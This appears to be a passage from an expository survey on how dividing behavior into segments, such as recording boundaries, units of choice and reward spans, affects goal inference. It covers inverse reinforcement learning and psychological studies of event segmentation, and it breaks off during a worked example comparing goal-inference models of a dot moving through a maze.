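# How the division of behavior into goals shapes what is learned from demonstrations

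## Inferring goals from behavior, and three places where it is cut

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person or an animal wants from a record of what it does. In reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a number for how good each situation or action is, and a program learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. IRL reverses this by inferring the reward from the behavior. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the problem its standard form in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They had two uses in mind: passing a skill from an expert to a machine, and finding out what a natural system is optimizing.

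Economists had been working on much the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys both fields and shows that they arrived at nearly the same equations. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where a model with 360 million parameters learned from 110 million trips how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 percent. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) describes an early success in which a model helicopter learned advanced maneuvers from a human pilot's preferences over 24 features of the flight.

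A method that infers goals from behavior must first divide the behavior into pieces, and researchers rarely discuss the division they use. For example, someone might walk to work, stop for coffee, answer a message at the counter and walk on. This could be one journey, four activities or several hundred steps. Coffee is the goal if the walk to the café counts as a separate journey, but an interruption of some minutes if that walk counts as part of the trip to work. The forum post *IRL in General Environments* complains that accounts of IRL often leave open how raw observations turn into a record of actions, and which other actions the person could have taken. In the comments, a researcher strongly objected to the suggestion that people in the field think IRL is nearly finished, but did not dispute this gap.

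### Rewards, values and noisy choices

The input to IRL is a demonstration, or trajectory, which is a recorded sequence of situations and the actions someone took in them. A segment is a stretch of a demonstration that a method treats as one unit, and a cut, or boundary, is the point where one segment ends and the next begins.

Most IRL methods model the demonstration as behavior in a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of situations $s$, a set of actions $a$, a rule $p(s'\mid s,a)$ for the chance that action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to situation $s'$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present situation and action, not on how the person got there. The IRL learner typically starts with all of these except $r$.

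A policy is a rule that gives the chance of each action in each situation. The value of a situation, $V(s)$, is the total reward that someone following the policy can expect from that situation onward. The value of taking action $a$ is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the situation it leads to.

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

An observer can easily confuse reward with value. A bus stop has a high value for someone who wants to get home, even if that person does not enjoy being there. Getting home is a terminal goal, wanted for itself, and reaching the stop is an instrumental goal, wanted as a means. The stop is a subgoal, a situation to aim for on the way to something else. The observer sees the same hurried walk whether the person's reward lies at the stop or at home.

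People also do not always take the best action, so most current methods allow for noise. The usual assumption is Boltzmann choice, which makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$P(a\mid s,r) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\alpha Q(s,a')}}$$

When $\alpha$ is zero, the person picks at random, and as $\alpha$ grows, the probability of choosing the best action approaches one. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) treats $\alpha$ as the degree of confidence in the person's ability to choose well. In economists' reading, the person always chooses the best action, but some of the reasons, such as a mood or a sore foot, are visible only to that person, so the choices look random to everyone else.

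One step is not a demonstration. To get from single choices to a whole record, Ramachandran and Amir make two assumptions about the person. The person is trying to maximize total reward, and is not, for instance, exploring. And the person's policy is stationary: it does not change over time and does not depend on earlier actions or observations. It then becomes legitimate to multiply the steps together as if they were independent pieces of evidence:

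$$P(\text{demonstration}\mid r) = \prod_{t=1}^{k} P(a_t\mid s_t, r)$$

This product is the standard likelihood. Multiplying it by each candidate reward's prior probability, then rescaling so that the results add up to one, gives the probability of each reward given the record. Rawat and Rust write essentially the same product for the economists' models, but also multiply over the people in the data. A flat learner is one that works this way, with single-step choices and one fixed reward for the whole demonstration.

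### Many rewards fit the same behavior

Even with all of this, IRL has no unique answer. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing the most awkward case, a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good and any behavior optimal. Descriptions of the method still routinely mention this ambiguity, and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) also mentions the all-zero reward. Boltzmann choice rules out that reward, because someone with nothing to gain would choose at random and people mostly don't, but it leaves many other rewards that fit the same behavior.

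Ramachandran and Amir give an example with four situations, in which the person keeps returning to one of them, $s_1$. From there, the person's usual action leads back to $s_1$ with probability 0.4, and to $s_2$ or $s_3$ with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at $s_1$ explains the returns, but so does a high reward at $s_2$ or $s_3$, since $s_1$ leads to both. We therefore can't tell from the record alone whether the person likes $s_1$ itself or goes there to reach $s_2$ or $s_3$.

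The general form of this ambiguity is a recipe for making new rewards out of old ones. Take any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, pay the person that number on arrival (discounted by one step) and charge it again on departure:

$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

Rawat and Rust explain that every reward built in this way produces exactly the same behavior as the original. Suppose there is no discounting, and someone gets 10 points of pleasure from entering a town square and 10 points of displeasure from leaving it. These cancel over any walk that passes through the square, so this person walks just like someone who is indifferent to it. The two people would behave differently if both were offered a job on the square, so that the walk ended there. The ambiguity therefore matters in practice, because rewards that fit the recorded behavior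 equally well can have different implications for what the person would do, or would want, under new conditions.

For a person with $\alpha = 1$, one member of this family sets the reward of each action equal to the logarithm of the probability with which the person takes it. The fit is perfect, and Rawat and Rust use the example as a warning, because this reward is the true one plus the (discounted) change in value from one situation to the next. It therefore treats everything instrumental as terminal. Every situation has a value of zero under this reward, so the commuter has nothing to look forward to and hurries to the bus stop for the sake of hurrying there. An analyst who treated every step as a complete episode, with nothing after it, could arrive at the same reward.

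If the reward can also change over time, there is even more freedom in choosing it. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes every time-varying reward that could produce a known policy over a fixed number of steps. For any choice of values for each situation at each moment, with zero after the last step, exactly one such reward produces the policy and has those values. This leaves one free number per situation per moment, compared with one per situation in the recipe with $h$, where the reward is fixed and the horizon is endless.

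*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that a trajectory gives only a partial policy, covering the situations the person happened to visit. The inferred reward therefore has to be consistent only with what the person did in those situations, not with what they would have done elsewhere.

Researchers deal with this by adding assumptions. One common approach is to fix the reward of a particular action in every situation. A study of serialized fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, for example, sets the reward for quitting a story to exactly zero. If the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards will be wrong too, but the model will fit the behavior just as well. Another approach is to write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, such as distance and scenery, and look for weights under which the model accumulates as much of each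 feature as the person did, though several sets of weights can do this. A third is to rely on a prior over rewards. For planning problems, Ramachandran and Amir suggest one under which most situations have low rewards and a few, the goals, have high ones. That seems sensible for someone crossing a city, but it means that the inferred goals come partly from the prior. Researchers have also proved results about when behavior in several different environments determines a reward.

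### Options, and comparisons between clips

Nobody plans a trip muscle by muscle. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, start from a traveler who first decides whether to visit a distant city at all, then whether to fly or drive, then how to get a taxi, and so on down to dialing each digit of the taxi company's number. An ordinary MDP has only one size of action, the single step. Their remedy is the option, a ready-made course of action that someone can choose as a whole. It has three components:

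- a starting set: the situations in which the option is available;
- a policy: what to do while the option is running;
- a stopping rule: for each situation, the probability that the option ends there.

Their example is opening a door. The option is available wherever there is a door, its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and it stops once the door is open. A single action also counts as an option that always lasts one step, so a model with options includes the ordinary model as a special case.

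Options cause trouble for the standard likelihood, for a reason Sutton and colleagues give in their work on planning rather than inference. Suppose a person has two options, "go to the station" and "go home", and both lead past the same corner. The person turns left there under one option and right under the other, so the action depends on which option is running, and that depends on something that happened several streets earlier. The step-by-step behavior of someone who chooses among options will therefore usually not depend on the present situation alone, even if the options and the choice among them are simple. The assumption of a stationary policy then fails, and we can no longer multiply the probabilities of the steps as if each were independent evidence. Cundy and Filan (2018), in *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, respond by applying Boltzmann choice to options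 instead of steps.

Preference learning infers what people want from comparisons rather than demonstrations. A person looks at two pieces of behavior, often short video clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. From many such choices, a program infers a reward function under which the chosen pieces tend to score higher than the rejected ones. This helps where demonstrations are hard to give, because the person does not need to be able to perform the task. The behavior still has to be cut into pieces, but the experimenter does this in advance by deciding where each clip begins and how long it runs.

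### Where each cut enters the likelihood

For demonstrations, the division of behavior enters at three separate places, and a method can get one of them right and another wrong.

The recording boundary is where the data given to the learner start and stop. In the likelihood, it is the range of the product, from step 1 to step $k$, so whatever the person did before or afterwards contributes no factor. The boundary can also affect the value $Q$ inside each factor, because the learner needs some assumption about what comes after the last step. Sutton and colleagues describe two conventions: in an endless task, the value of a situation includes rewards indefinitely into the future, while in a task made up of episodes, it includes rewards only until the episode ends. An analyst who treats the end of the file as the end of the episode is therefore claiming that nothing beyond the file's end influenced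 the person. If something did, the learner has to account for its influence with reward inside the file.

The unit of choice is what the person is assumed to choose at one time, such as a single step or a whole route. It determines what each factor of the product stands for and which alternatives the denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over. Flat learners have one factor per step. Maximum entropy IRL, another standard method, has one per trajectory. *Learning Options from Demonstration using Skill Segmentation* (2020) presents it in a form where the probability of an entire path is proportional to the exponential of its total reward.

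Modeling behavior as a series of steps and modeling it as a choice among whole paths can give different results even when the reward is not in dispute. For example, there might be three equally good routes, one that leaves the first crossing on the left and two that leave it on the right and separate later. A learner that weights whole paths equally assigns a third to each. Ramachandran and Amir's step-wise formula gives the left-hand route a half and each of the others a quarter, merely because those two share their first stretch. Rawat and Rust call this label bias, and say it disappears if the value of each step accounts for all the branching and noisy choosing still ahead. With that correction, the two methods are equivalent as long as the outcomes of actions are certain. The size of the unit therefore sometimes makes no real difference, but the list of alternatives still does, and both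 methods in their usual form compare what the person did with every route that was physically possible.

The reward span is the stretch of behavior over which one fixed reward function is assumed to hold. In the likelihood, every factor from the first step to the last is conditioned on the same $r$. Michini and How, in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that algorithms looking for a single reward to explain all the observations have to search through very complicated rewards, whereas much simpler ones will do if the observations are first divided into smaller groups. If someone fetches a parcel and then goes for a swim, explaining the whole afternoon takes one complicated reward, or two simple ones if it is cut at the post office. But as with time-varying rewards, enough cuts will let almost any behavior fit almost any explanation.

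### A walk through the square

These decisions can greatly affect which goals are inferred, as a small example shows. A person can walk to the office directly, in 4 steps, or through a square, in 6. Each step costs 1, the Boltzmann parameter $\alpha$ is 1, there is no discounting, and only the choice at the fork counts. The person goes through the square on all five observed days. The task is to infer whether the person likes the square.

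A flat learner compares two possible rewards for the square, 4 and 0. If the reward is 4, the detour has a value of 4 − 6 = −2 and the direct route has a value of −4, so Boltzmann choice gives the detour a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 0.881. If the reward is 0, the values are −6 and −4, and the probability of the detour is 0.119. Each day on the detour therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the reward of 4 by 0.881/0.119, which is $e^2$, or about 7.4. If the two rewards were equally likely at the start, then after five days the odds that the person likes the square are $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1.

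Now suppose that the person always walks through the square out of habit and never considers the direct route. In the language of options, the person has a single option, "walk to work", which leads through the square. The denominator of the Boltzmann formula then has only one term, so the probability of the detour is 1 whether or not the person likes the square. Watching the person for five days, or five hundred, therefore gives no evidence about which is true.

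Cundy and Filan describe an everyday case with the same structure. Someone crossing a city may choose between walking and taking a taxi, because those have worked before, and never think of borrowing a friend's bicycle, which would have been fastest. If they take the taxi, a learner that includes the bicycle among their options is liable to conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

A more careful learner would consider both accounts of the planning, giving them even prior odds and doing the same for the two rewards. The probability of five detours is then $0.881^5 = 0.530$ for a chooser who likes the square, 0.00002 for a chooser who doesn't, and 1 for someone acting out of habit, whether or not they like the square. The odds that the person likes the square are (0.530 + 1)/(0.00002 + 1), or about 1.5 to 1. They fall from 22,000 to 1 only because the learner allows that the person may not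 have been choosing between these two routes.

The odds in favor of the square peak at about 1.75 to 1 after two days and fall to 1.28 to 1 after ten days of the same detour, because the person's perfect regularity increasingly favors habit. Four detours in five days would be much better evidence of a liking for the square than five, because the one direct trip would rule out the habit account, which allows no exceptions. The odds in favor of the square would then be $e^6$, about 400 to 1.

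The habit may itself be evidence of a preference, since a person who likes the square is more likely to have formed a habit of crossing it. A learner that took this into account would end up above 1.5 to 1. How far above depends on how the habit began, which the learner cannot tell from these five days.

The list of alternatives matters even without any habits. Suppose the person chooses among whole routes, and the learner counts passing the fountain in the square on the left and on the right as two different routes. Two routes through the square now compete with one direct route, so a person who is indifferent to the square would take the detour with a probability of 0.213 instead of 0.119. The same five days now give odds of about 1,600 to 1, only because the square was divided more finely.

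Where the recording starts and stops can also change the answer. If a phone starts logging only once the person is in the square, the record omits the choice at the fork and the odds stay even. If the phone stops logging in the square, a learner that takes the end of the log for the end of the walk will assign a reward to the square, because the record doesn't show that the person was going on to the office.

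To illustrate the reward span, suppose instead that the person goes through the square from Monday to Wednesday, walks directly on Thursday and Friday, and chooses between the routes anew each morning. Each detour multiplies the odds that the person likes the square by 7.4, and each direct walk divides them by 7.4. With one reward for the whole week, three detours and two direct walks leave odds of 7.4 to 1 in favor. With a cut after Wednesday, the odds are about 400 to 1 in favor for the first three days and 55 to 1 against for the last two. A market in the square until Wednesday could explain the change. The divided account makes the week about 55 times more probable than the best single reward does. That ratio alone does not justify the cut, because an extra cut in the reward can never make the best fit worse. A learner that is free to add cuts therefore needs a prior that penalizes each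 one, and the walks do not determine the size of that penalty.

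## Viewers who mark where one event ends and the next begins

The simplest way to find out how people divide behavior is to ask them. In the standard task, which the psychologist Darren Newtson introduced in 1973, people watch a film of someone doing something ordinary and press a button whenever they judge that one meaningful action has ended and another has begun. The instructions in *Task and Observer Skill Factors in Accuracy of Assessment of Performance* (Newtson, 1977) give the example of a man who lights a cigarette and then returns the matches to his pocket. A viewer might press the button when he stops lighting the cigarette and starts putting the matches away. The experimenter also tells viewers that there is no right or wrong way to do the task, and a recorder logs the time of each press.

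Newtson's other example is someone who turns, walks to a door, pushes it closed, turns again and walks back. A viewer can see this as five actions or as one, closing the door. Earlier, in 1963, H. R. Dickman had asked people to watch a film and then sort cards describing its smallest actions into "happenings". They agreed closely at some points and varied widely at others, because they were working at different levels of a hierarchy of goals and subgoals. Some versions of the button task therefore fix the level by asking viewers to mark either the smallest units that seem natural and meaningful (fine units) or the largest (coarse units).

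Each press is a cut, in the sense used above. A press alone does not show whether the viewer saw the end of something the actor had chosen as a whole, a change in what the actor wanted, or just a large movement.

### How far viewers agree

Newtson showed 57 students eight short films, including ones of a man pacing and answering a phone, a woman setting a table and an interpretive dance, and repeated the session five weeks later. The number of units a student marked in a film correlated between the two sessions at .76 for fine units, .63 for coarse units and .85 when students chose their own level. The two-second intervals with many marks in the first session also tended to have many in the second, with correlations of .61 to .63. Students who divided one film finely also divided the others finely, so people seem to have a characteristic rate. The pattern of marks in one film barely correlated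 with the pattern in another, however, so students were not marking to a rhythm.

Viewers also agree with each other. Su and Swallow (2024), in *People can reliably detect action changes and goal changes during naturalistic perception*, showed 135 students films of a woman tidying an office and a man doing laundry, each shot both from a tripod and from a camera on the actor's forehead. The students' presses clustered 1.4 to 2.9 times as strongly as randomly timed ones would. Each viewer's agreement with the group was scored from 0 to 1, the lowest and highest values possible given how many times that viewer pressed. Viewers averaged .59 with people who saw the same camera angle and .57 with people who saw the other one. They therefore respond mostly to the activity itself rather than to a particular view of it.

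Pressing a button might itself create the units. To test this, Newtson cut between a sixth and half a second out of nine short films, both at places that other viewers had marked as boundaries and at places inside units, and asked 21 new viewers to report missing action. They noticed the gaps at boundaries much more often. Newtson took this as a sign that a perceived unit holds together and hides small interruptions. But people also move more at boundaries, so a cut there may simply leave a bigger jump. Brain scans give better evidence. Kurby and Zacks, in *Segmentation in the perception and memory of events*, review a study in which people watched films in a scanner without knowing that they would later have to divide them into events. During that first viewing, activity in several brain regions rose at the points they later marked as boundaries.

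Coarse units are largely made up of fine ones. In *Segmenting Ambiguous Events*, Martin and Tversky (2003) had students divide 84-second animations twice, and the students marked an average of 20.7 fine and 8.5 coarse boundaries. The coarse boundaries fell an average of 1.10 seconds from the nearest fine boundary. Random presses would also have landed close to one, because there were so many, but the expected distance by chance was 1.71 seconds. In *The Shape of Action*, Hard, Recchia and Tversky (2011) asked students to divide films of everyday activities at three levels, and the units averaged 6.8, 16.0 and 42.0 seconds. However, the researchers had first shown the students how activities break down into parts, which encouraged them to look for a hierarchy.

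Su and Swallow avoided that problem by having different people mark the two levels. Some viewers marked changes of action, such as from putting a key in a lock to turning it, and others marked changes of goal. The first group marked 18.1 changes a minute and the second 3.9, and the goal changes fell closer to action changes than chance would predict. If a goal ends when its last action does, goal changes should fall just after the nearest action change, but they did not reliably do so. Kurby and Zacks report that coarse boundaries do fall just after fine ones, but in studies where the same person marks both. Comparing different people may have obscured this order.

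### A theory of why people feel a boundary

The leading explanation is event segmentation theory. In *Event Perception*, Zacks, Speer and colleagues (2007) start from the idea that people constantly predict what they are about to see. To do so, a viewer keeps an event model, a representation of what is happening now, in working memory. The model draws on stored knowledge of how such activities usually go. Most of the time it takes in no new information from the senses, so a brief distraction does not disturb it.

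The brain compares each prediction from its current model of the event with what happens, and keeps the model unchanged as long as the predictions are good. When errors suddenly increase, the brain discards the model and builds a new one from stored knowledge and information about the present scene. Predictions then improve, and new input again stops changing the model. The viewer experiences the replacement as the end of one event and the start of another.

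Zacks and colleagues give the example of a man scraping plates before washing them. After two plates, a viewer expects a third because the movements follow a pattern, scraping one plate usually leads to scraping another, and the man seems to want to get through the pile. Once he has scraped the last plate, none of this helps to predict what he will do next, and the viewer feels a boundary. To explain how small events nest within larger ones, the theory proposes that people keep several event models at once. The end of each plate causes a small, brief rise in prediction error, enough to replace a short-term model. Only a larger and longer rise, such as the one when he finishes the dishes, replaces the model of the whole activity.

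A computer simulation shows that the mechanism can work. A neural network learned to predict the movements of 18 points on an actor's body, and its errors were larger between actions than within them. It updated its representation of the current action when its error jumped, which improved its predictions. However, the programmers had put the actions in random order, so the transitions between them were bound to be hard to predict. Researchers still disagree about what triggers an update in people. It might be a change in the features of the scene, or an inference that the behavior has a new cause, such as a new goal.

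If the theory is right, a boundary depends on what the viewer knows. Someone who had seen the man's list of chores could predict his switch from the plates to the floor, and might feel only a weak boundary where his goal changed. If the phone rang while he was scraping, viewers would probably feel a strong boundary, even though the call was not part of his plan.

### Whether cuts follow movement or goals

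If viewers press a button when a goal ends, their presses are direct evidence of what the actor wanted, but presses at large movements are useful only to the extent that those movements coincide with the ends of goals.

Movement clearly affects where viewers mark boundaries. Hard and colleagues turned films into slideshows with one frame per second and measured how much the picture changed from each frame to the next. It changed more at boundaries than elsewhere, and most at coarse ones. The students, who had not yet been told about dividing the films into events, also looked longer at the boundary frames. The amount of change explained the extra looking at fine boundaries but only some of it at coarser ones. At coarser boundaries, viewers may also have been responding to goals, or to movements that can't be detected by counting changed pixels.

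Martin and Tversky examined both where people divided animated films into events and whether they described the action in terms of goals. The films showed geometric shapes moving in ways that could pass for a chase or a game of hide-and-seek. Among people who divided the films on first viewing, 39 percent of the clauses in their descriptions mentioned intentional actions, such as hiding, and the rest were about shapes moving or rotating. Among people who had already watched each film five times, 69 percent of the clauses mentioned intentional actions. The second group marked fewer boundaries, but in much the same places. Martin and Tversky conclude that people can divide behavior by its movements first and work out the goals later. They add that a shape's path and its apparent intention are unusually closely linked, more so than the hand movements and purposes of someone making a bed.

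This is partly encouraging for methods that have to cut a recording before the goals are known, since sensible cuts do not seem to require knowing them. But the same cuts were compatible with very different accounts of the shapes' goals, including that they had none.

*A Goal Bias in Action* (Levine, Hirsh-Pasek and colleagues, 2017), the most detailed study of goals, used figure skating. Ten Olympic skating trainers watched a silent 172-second video of Michelle Kwan's short program from the 1998 Olympics, rewinding as often as they liked. They had to name each action sequence and mark its beginning and end. All ten named the same six jumps and spins, eight named a spiral sequence, and only five named a passage of circular footwork. For the six jumps and spins, the trainers' marks were spread over an average of 3.3 seconds for the beginning and 1.9 seconds for the end.

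Levine and colleagues then gave the ordinary button task to 25 other skaters and trainers and to 46 novices, half of whom had watched the video once beforehand. The time windows for the beginnings and ends that the trainers had identified earlier covered 28 percent of the video. They contained 69 percent of the experts' presses, 55 percent of those from novices who had already seen the video and 50 percent of those from the other novices. All three groups marked more ends than beginnings. Random presses would have landed on beginnings more often, because the trainers had disagreed more about when those occurred, which made their windows wider.

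To find out whether viewers were following details of the movement, Levine and colleagues played the video backwards to another 24 novices. Reversal turns each beginning into an end and makes each movement harder to predict from the one before. The novices still marked the new ends more often than the new beginnings, as others had with the original, although the researchers had expected the preference for ends to disappear. Most were surprised to learn that the video had been reversed, or said they had noticed something odd only in the last few seconds.

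A reversed spin is still a unified movement that looks different from the gliding around it, so picking it out doesn't show that people see goals whatever the movements look like. Levine and colleagues accept that their novices may have relied on this unity, and Mathis and Papafragou raise the same problem in *Agents' goals affect construal of event endpoints*.

Su and Swallow come closer to separating the two. They tried to predict where viewers would mark event boundaries from changes in the image and from the moments when the actor touched or let go of an object. These visual features explained 4 percent of the variation in presses. Adding the moments at which other viewers had marked goal changes raised this to 10.5 percent, and adding action changes as well raised it to 15 percent. So perceived goals help predict boundaries beyond these visual measures, although most of the variation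 remains unexplained. However, Su and Swallow partly chose the level of the goals, since they told viewers to mark goals that cover a sequence of behavior and gave entering one's home as an example.

Mathis and Papafragou tested the effect of goals without showing any movement. Their participants read a sentence about what someone wanted, saw a still picture of, for example, a partly peeled orange, and answered whether she had peeled it. They were more likely to say yes if she wanted a garnish than if she wanted to eat the orange for breakfast. Since the picture was the same, the difference must have come from the stated goal. This shows that knowing a goal can change where people place the end of a single event, but not that people use goals in the same way to divide a continuous film.

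### Unclear goals and expert eyes

The size of the units also depends on how well viewers understand what they see. In a second experiment from 1973, Newtson showed people a film of a man assembling a molecular model. Some viewers saw a version with 30 seconds of unexpected action inserted, and they used finer units afterwards. Newtson had predicted this, reasoning that puzzled people look for more information. Mathis and Papafragou cite two further studies in which people divided behavior more finely when they were uncertain about its goal.

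Martin and Tversky's results with animations fit the same pattern. People who had watched the films five times, and who mostly saw intentional actions, marked 15.3 fine and 5.8 coarse boundaries, compared with 20.7 and 8.5 for first-time viewers. The number of units people mark depends on more than understanding. Newtson found that students marked somewhat fewer when bursts of noise interrupted the film, which he attributed to arousal.

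Inferring goals from segments is circular, because the segments viewers see depend partly on the goals they have already guessed. A person can go back and merge five puzzling movements into one once their purpose becomes clear, but a program that cuts a recording once and then looks for a goal in each piece cannot.

Expertise has a less consistent effect. In the skating study, experts' presses matched the trainers' beginnings and ends better than novices' did, and watching once beforehand did not detectably help the novices. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which expert dancers marked fewer boundaries in a dance than non-dancers did. In another study they describe, expert saxophonists and novices divided the assembly of a saxophone in the same way. They suggest that nearly everyone has put together furniture or toys, whereas few people know where a spin begins. Experts also have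 names for what they see, and earlier work found that viewers who described events aloud divided them more consistently, so differences in language and culture may also matter.

### Fine units and judgments of the actor

Newtson's main experiment of 1973 bears most directly on whether dividing the same behavior differently leads viewers to different conclusions about a person. As he later described it, he told some viewers to mark the smallest meaningful actions in a film and others to mark the largest in the same film. Those who marked the smallest actions were more confident in their judgments of the actor and made finer distinctions in them. They were also more inclined to attribute his behavior to his character rather than his situation.

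Newtson had expected this from information theory, because more units should carry more information about the actor. That reasoning could go wrong if a viewer counts one choice as several. Suppose that closing a door multiplies the odds that someone likes privacy by 7.4, as each detour did for liking the square. If the person made one decision, to close the door, even odds should rise to 7.4 to 1. A viewer who saw the same film but counted the five movements as five independent choices would multiply by 7.4 five times and get odds of about 22,000 to 1.

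Newtson's experiment does not show that his viewers made this mistake. They may have been more confident because they had noticed more. *Memorial consequences of variation in behavior perception* supports that explanation. People told to use fine units later remembered the most details of an actor's behavior, followed by people who chose their own level, then people told to use coarse units. The paper presents this as the first direct evidence for Newtson's claim that viewers get more information when they divide behavior more finely.

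The evidence for an effect on judgments of character is weaker. In one experiment in the 1977 report, 60 men watched someone try to build a Tinkertoy tower within three minutes. Some would win two dollars if he succeeded, some 25 cents and some nothing. The men who could win two dollars marked an average of 12.2 units, compared with 22.2 and 20.5 in the other groups. But their impressions of the builder, and their confidence in those impressions, were no different.

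This experiment differed from the 1973 one because nobody told the men how finely to divide the behavior. The money may also have affected how they saw the builder, who failed, since the men with 25 cents at stake expected him to do better in future than the men with two dollars did. Still, the two groups differed greatly in how finely they divided the behavior, without the difference in judgment that the earlier result would suggest. Finer units may therefore not reliably make people read more character into behavior.

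### What viewers cannot tell us about the actor's plan

Viewers could agree perfectly on where events end and still be wrong about how the actor planned. The clearest case is the reversed skating film, whose viewers consistently marked ends where Kwan had been starting a jump or a spin. Nobody had planned the performance they were watching, but it looked to them like ordinary purposeful movement.

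For the film running forwards, there is some outside evidence of how Kwan planned her program. The rules for a short program required eight elements (three jumps, three spins and two step or spiral sequences), and skaters train for them as elements. It is therefore reasonable to think that she planned in something like the units the trainers named, but this conclusion rests on the rulebook and the training rather than on how many people pressed a button at the same moment.

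Films of everyday activity rarely come with explicit rules, but Su and Swallow's actors followed a rough script that told them what to do, with which objects and in what order. Comparing viewers' presses with that script would have been informative, but the study compares the presses only with each other and with visual changes. Even a close match would show only that viewers can recover the order of the instructions, not how the actors grouped them. An actor might treat "dust the bookcase, then write a note" as two tasks or as one errand.

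Likewise, everyone watching the walk through the square might mark a boundary where the street opens out and the walker changes direction, even if the walker goes that way out of habit and makes no decision there.

An alternative is to have people divide their own behavior. In a pilot study reported in *More Than Boundaries*, Sastre Gomez, Defina and colleagues found that people absorbed in what they were doing often forgot to press the button to mark event boundaries. The researchers instead had 41 volunteers wear a phone that took a picture every ten minutes for 14 days, and asked them to sort each day's pictures into events that evening or the next morning. From one event to the next, the probability of staying the same was 0.58 for the people present, 0.55 for the place, and only 0.07 for the activity. The volunteers recorded a purpose, either completing a routine or working toward a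 goal, for only 19 percent of events.

These volunteers knew far more about their intentions than any viewer could, but they divided up their day after it was over, while looking at pictures of it. Someone who planned a morning of shopping and cooking for a party as one event might later mark it as two, while someone who decided on each step along the way might later mark it as one. To find out which units people planned in, researchers need situations where planning in different units would lead to different choices.

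## Observers who guess the goal of a figure moving through a maze

Mazes are useful for studying such situations because the walls determine which routes are efficient. If a figure takes a longer route than necessary, an observer has to explain the extra steps, and different explanations divide the path at different places. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) begins with a woman who is walking down a street when she pauses, turns and runs back the other way. She might be heading erratically for one place, have changed her mind about where to go, or have finished one errand, such as posting a letter, and be hurrying to the next.

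Baker and colleagues turned each of these accounts into a model and compared it with people's judgments. In their approach, which they call inverse planning, the observer has an idea of how someone with a given goal would plan, and works backward from the path to the goal. The calculation is the same as in IRL, but the aim here is to describe how people infer goals, so a model succeeds if it gives the same answers as people.

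In the first experiment, 16 people watched animations of a dot on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. They were told to think of each dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of three targets. Target A was in the upper right corner, B in the lower right, and C in one of four places. A wall rose from the bottom edge, either solid or with a gap in the middle. Each of the 99 animations stopped before the dot reached its target, and viewers rated how likely each target was.

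### Three models of the same planner

All the models assume that the dot tends to take paths to its goal with a low total penalty. The penalty is 1 for a straight step, $\sqrt{2}$ for a diagonal step and 1 for standing still, and penalties end at the goal. The dot picks its steps by Boltzmann choice, which gives a probability $P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,g)$ that a dot with goal $g$ moves from square $s_t$ to square $s_{t+1}$. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, 2012) describes how each model turns these steps into a judgment.

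The fixed-goal model is a flat learner. It multiplies the probabilities of all the steps for each possible goal:

$$P(g\mid s_{1:T}) \propto P(g)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,g)$$

The changing-goal model allows the goal to be different at each step. With probability $c$, the dot draws a new goal at random from the targets, and otherwise it keeps the old one. The model updates its judgment after every step:

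$$P(g_t\mid s_{1:t+1}) \propto P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,g_t)\sum_{g_{t-1}}P(g_t\mid g_{t-1})\,P(g_{t-1}\mid s_{1:t})$$

The sum carries over the previous judgment but weakens it to allow for the chance that the goal has just changed, so old steps count for less than recent ones. Setting $c$ to 0 gives the fixed-goal model. If $c$ is 1, only the last step matters, and Baker and colleagues tested that version separately as a rule of thumb.

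In the subgoal model, the dot has a list of places $g_1,\dots,g_n$ to visit in order, the last of which is its final goal. The model cuts the path wherever the dot reaches the next place on the list:

$$P(s_{2:T}\mid s_1,g_{1:n}) = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\ \prod_{t=k_{i-1}}^{k_i-1}P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,g_i)$$

Here $k_0$ is 1 and $k_i$ is the time at which the dot reaches $g_i$, or the end of the recording if it has not reached it. The model computes the probability of each final goal by adding up the probabilities of all the lists that end with that goal. In the first two experiments, a list could contain at most one subgoal, which could be any square, and the parameter $\kappa$ was the prior probability that it contained one.

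The changing-goal model divides the reward span, while the subgoal model divides the path but keeps a single plan for all of it.

### One detour, three accounts

Suppose the wall has a gap, but the dot goes over the top of the wall anyway, then turns down toward B. Going over the top is efficient for A but a detour for B. To see how the models differ, we can leave out C and assume that the stretch over the wall is 20 times as probable for a dot heading for A as for one heading for B, and that the next step, downward, is 10 times as probable for a dot heading for B as for one heading for A.

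The fixed-goal model multiplies the two pieces of evidence, which gives odds of 2 to 1 in favor of A. It treats the downward step as a slip.

The changing-goal model also favors A by 20 to 1 at the top of the wall. If $c$ is 0.25 and the dot has one chance to change its goal there, the probability of A falls from 0.95 to 0.84 before the next step. The downward step then shifts the odds to about 1.9 to 1 in favor of B. Under this model, the dot was probably going to A and then switched to B.

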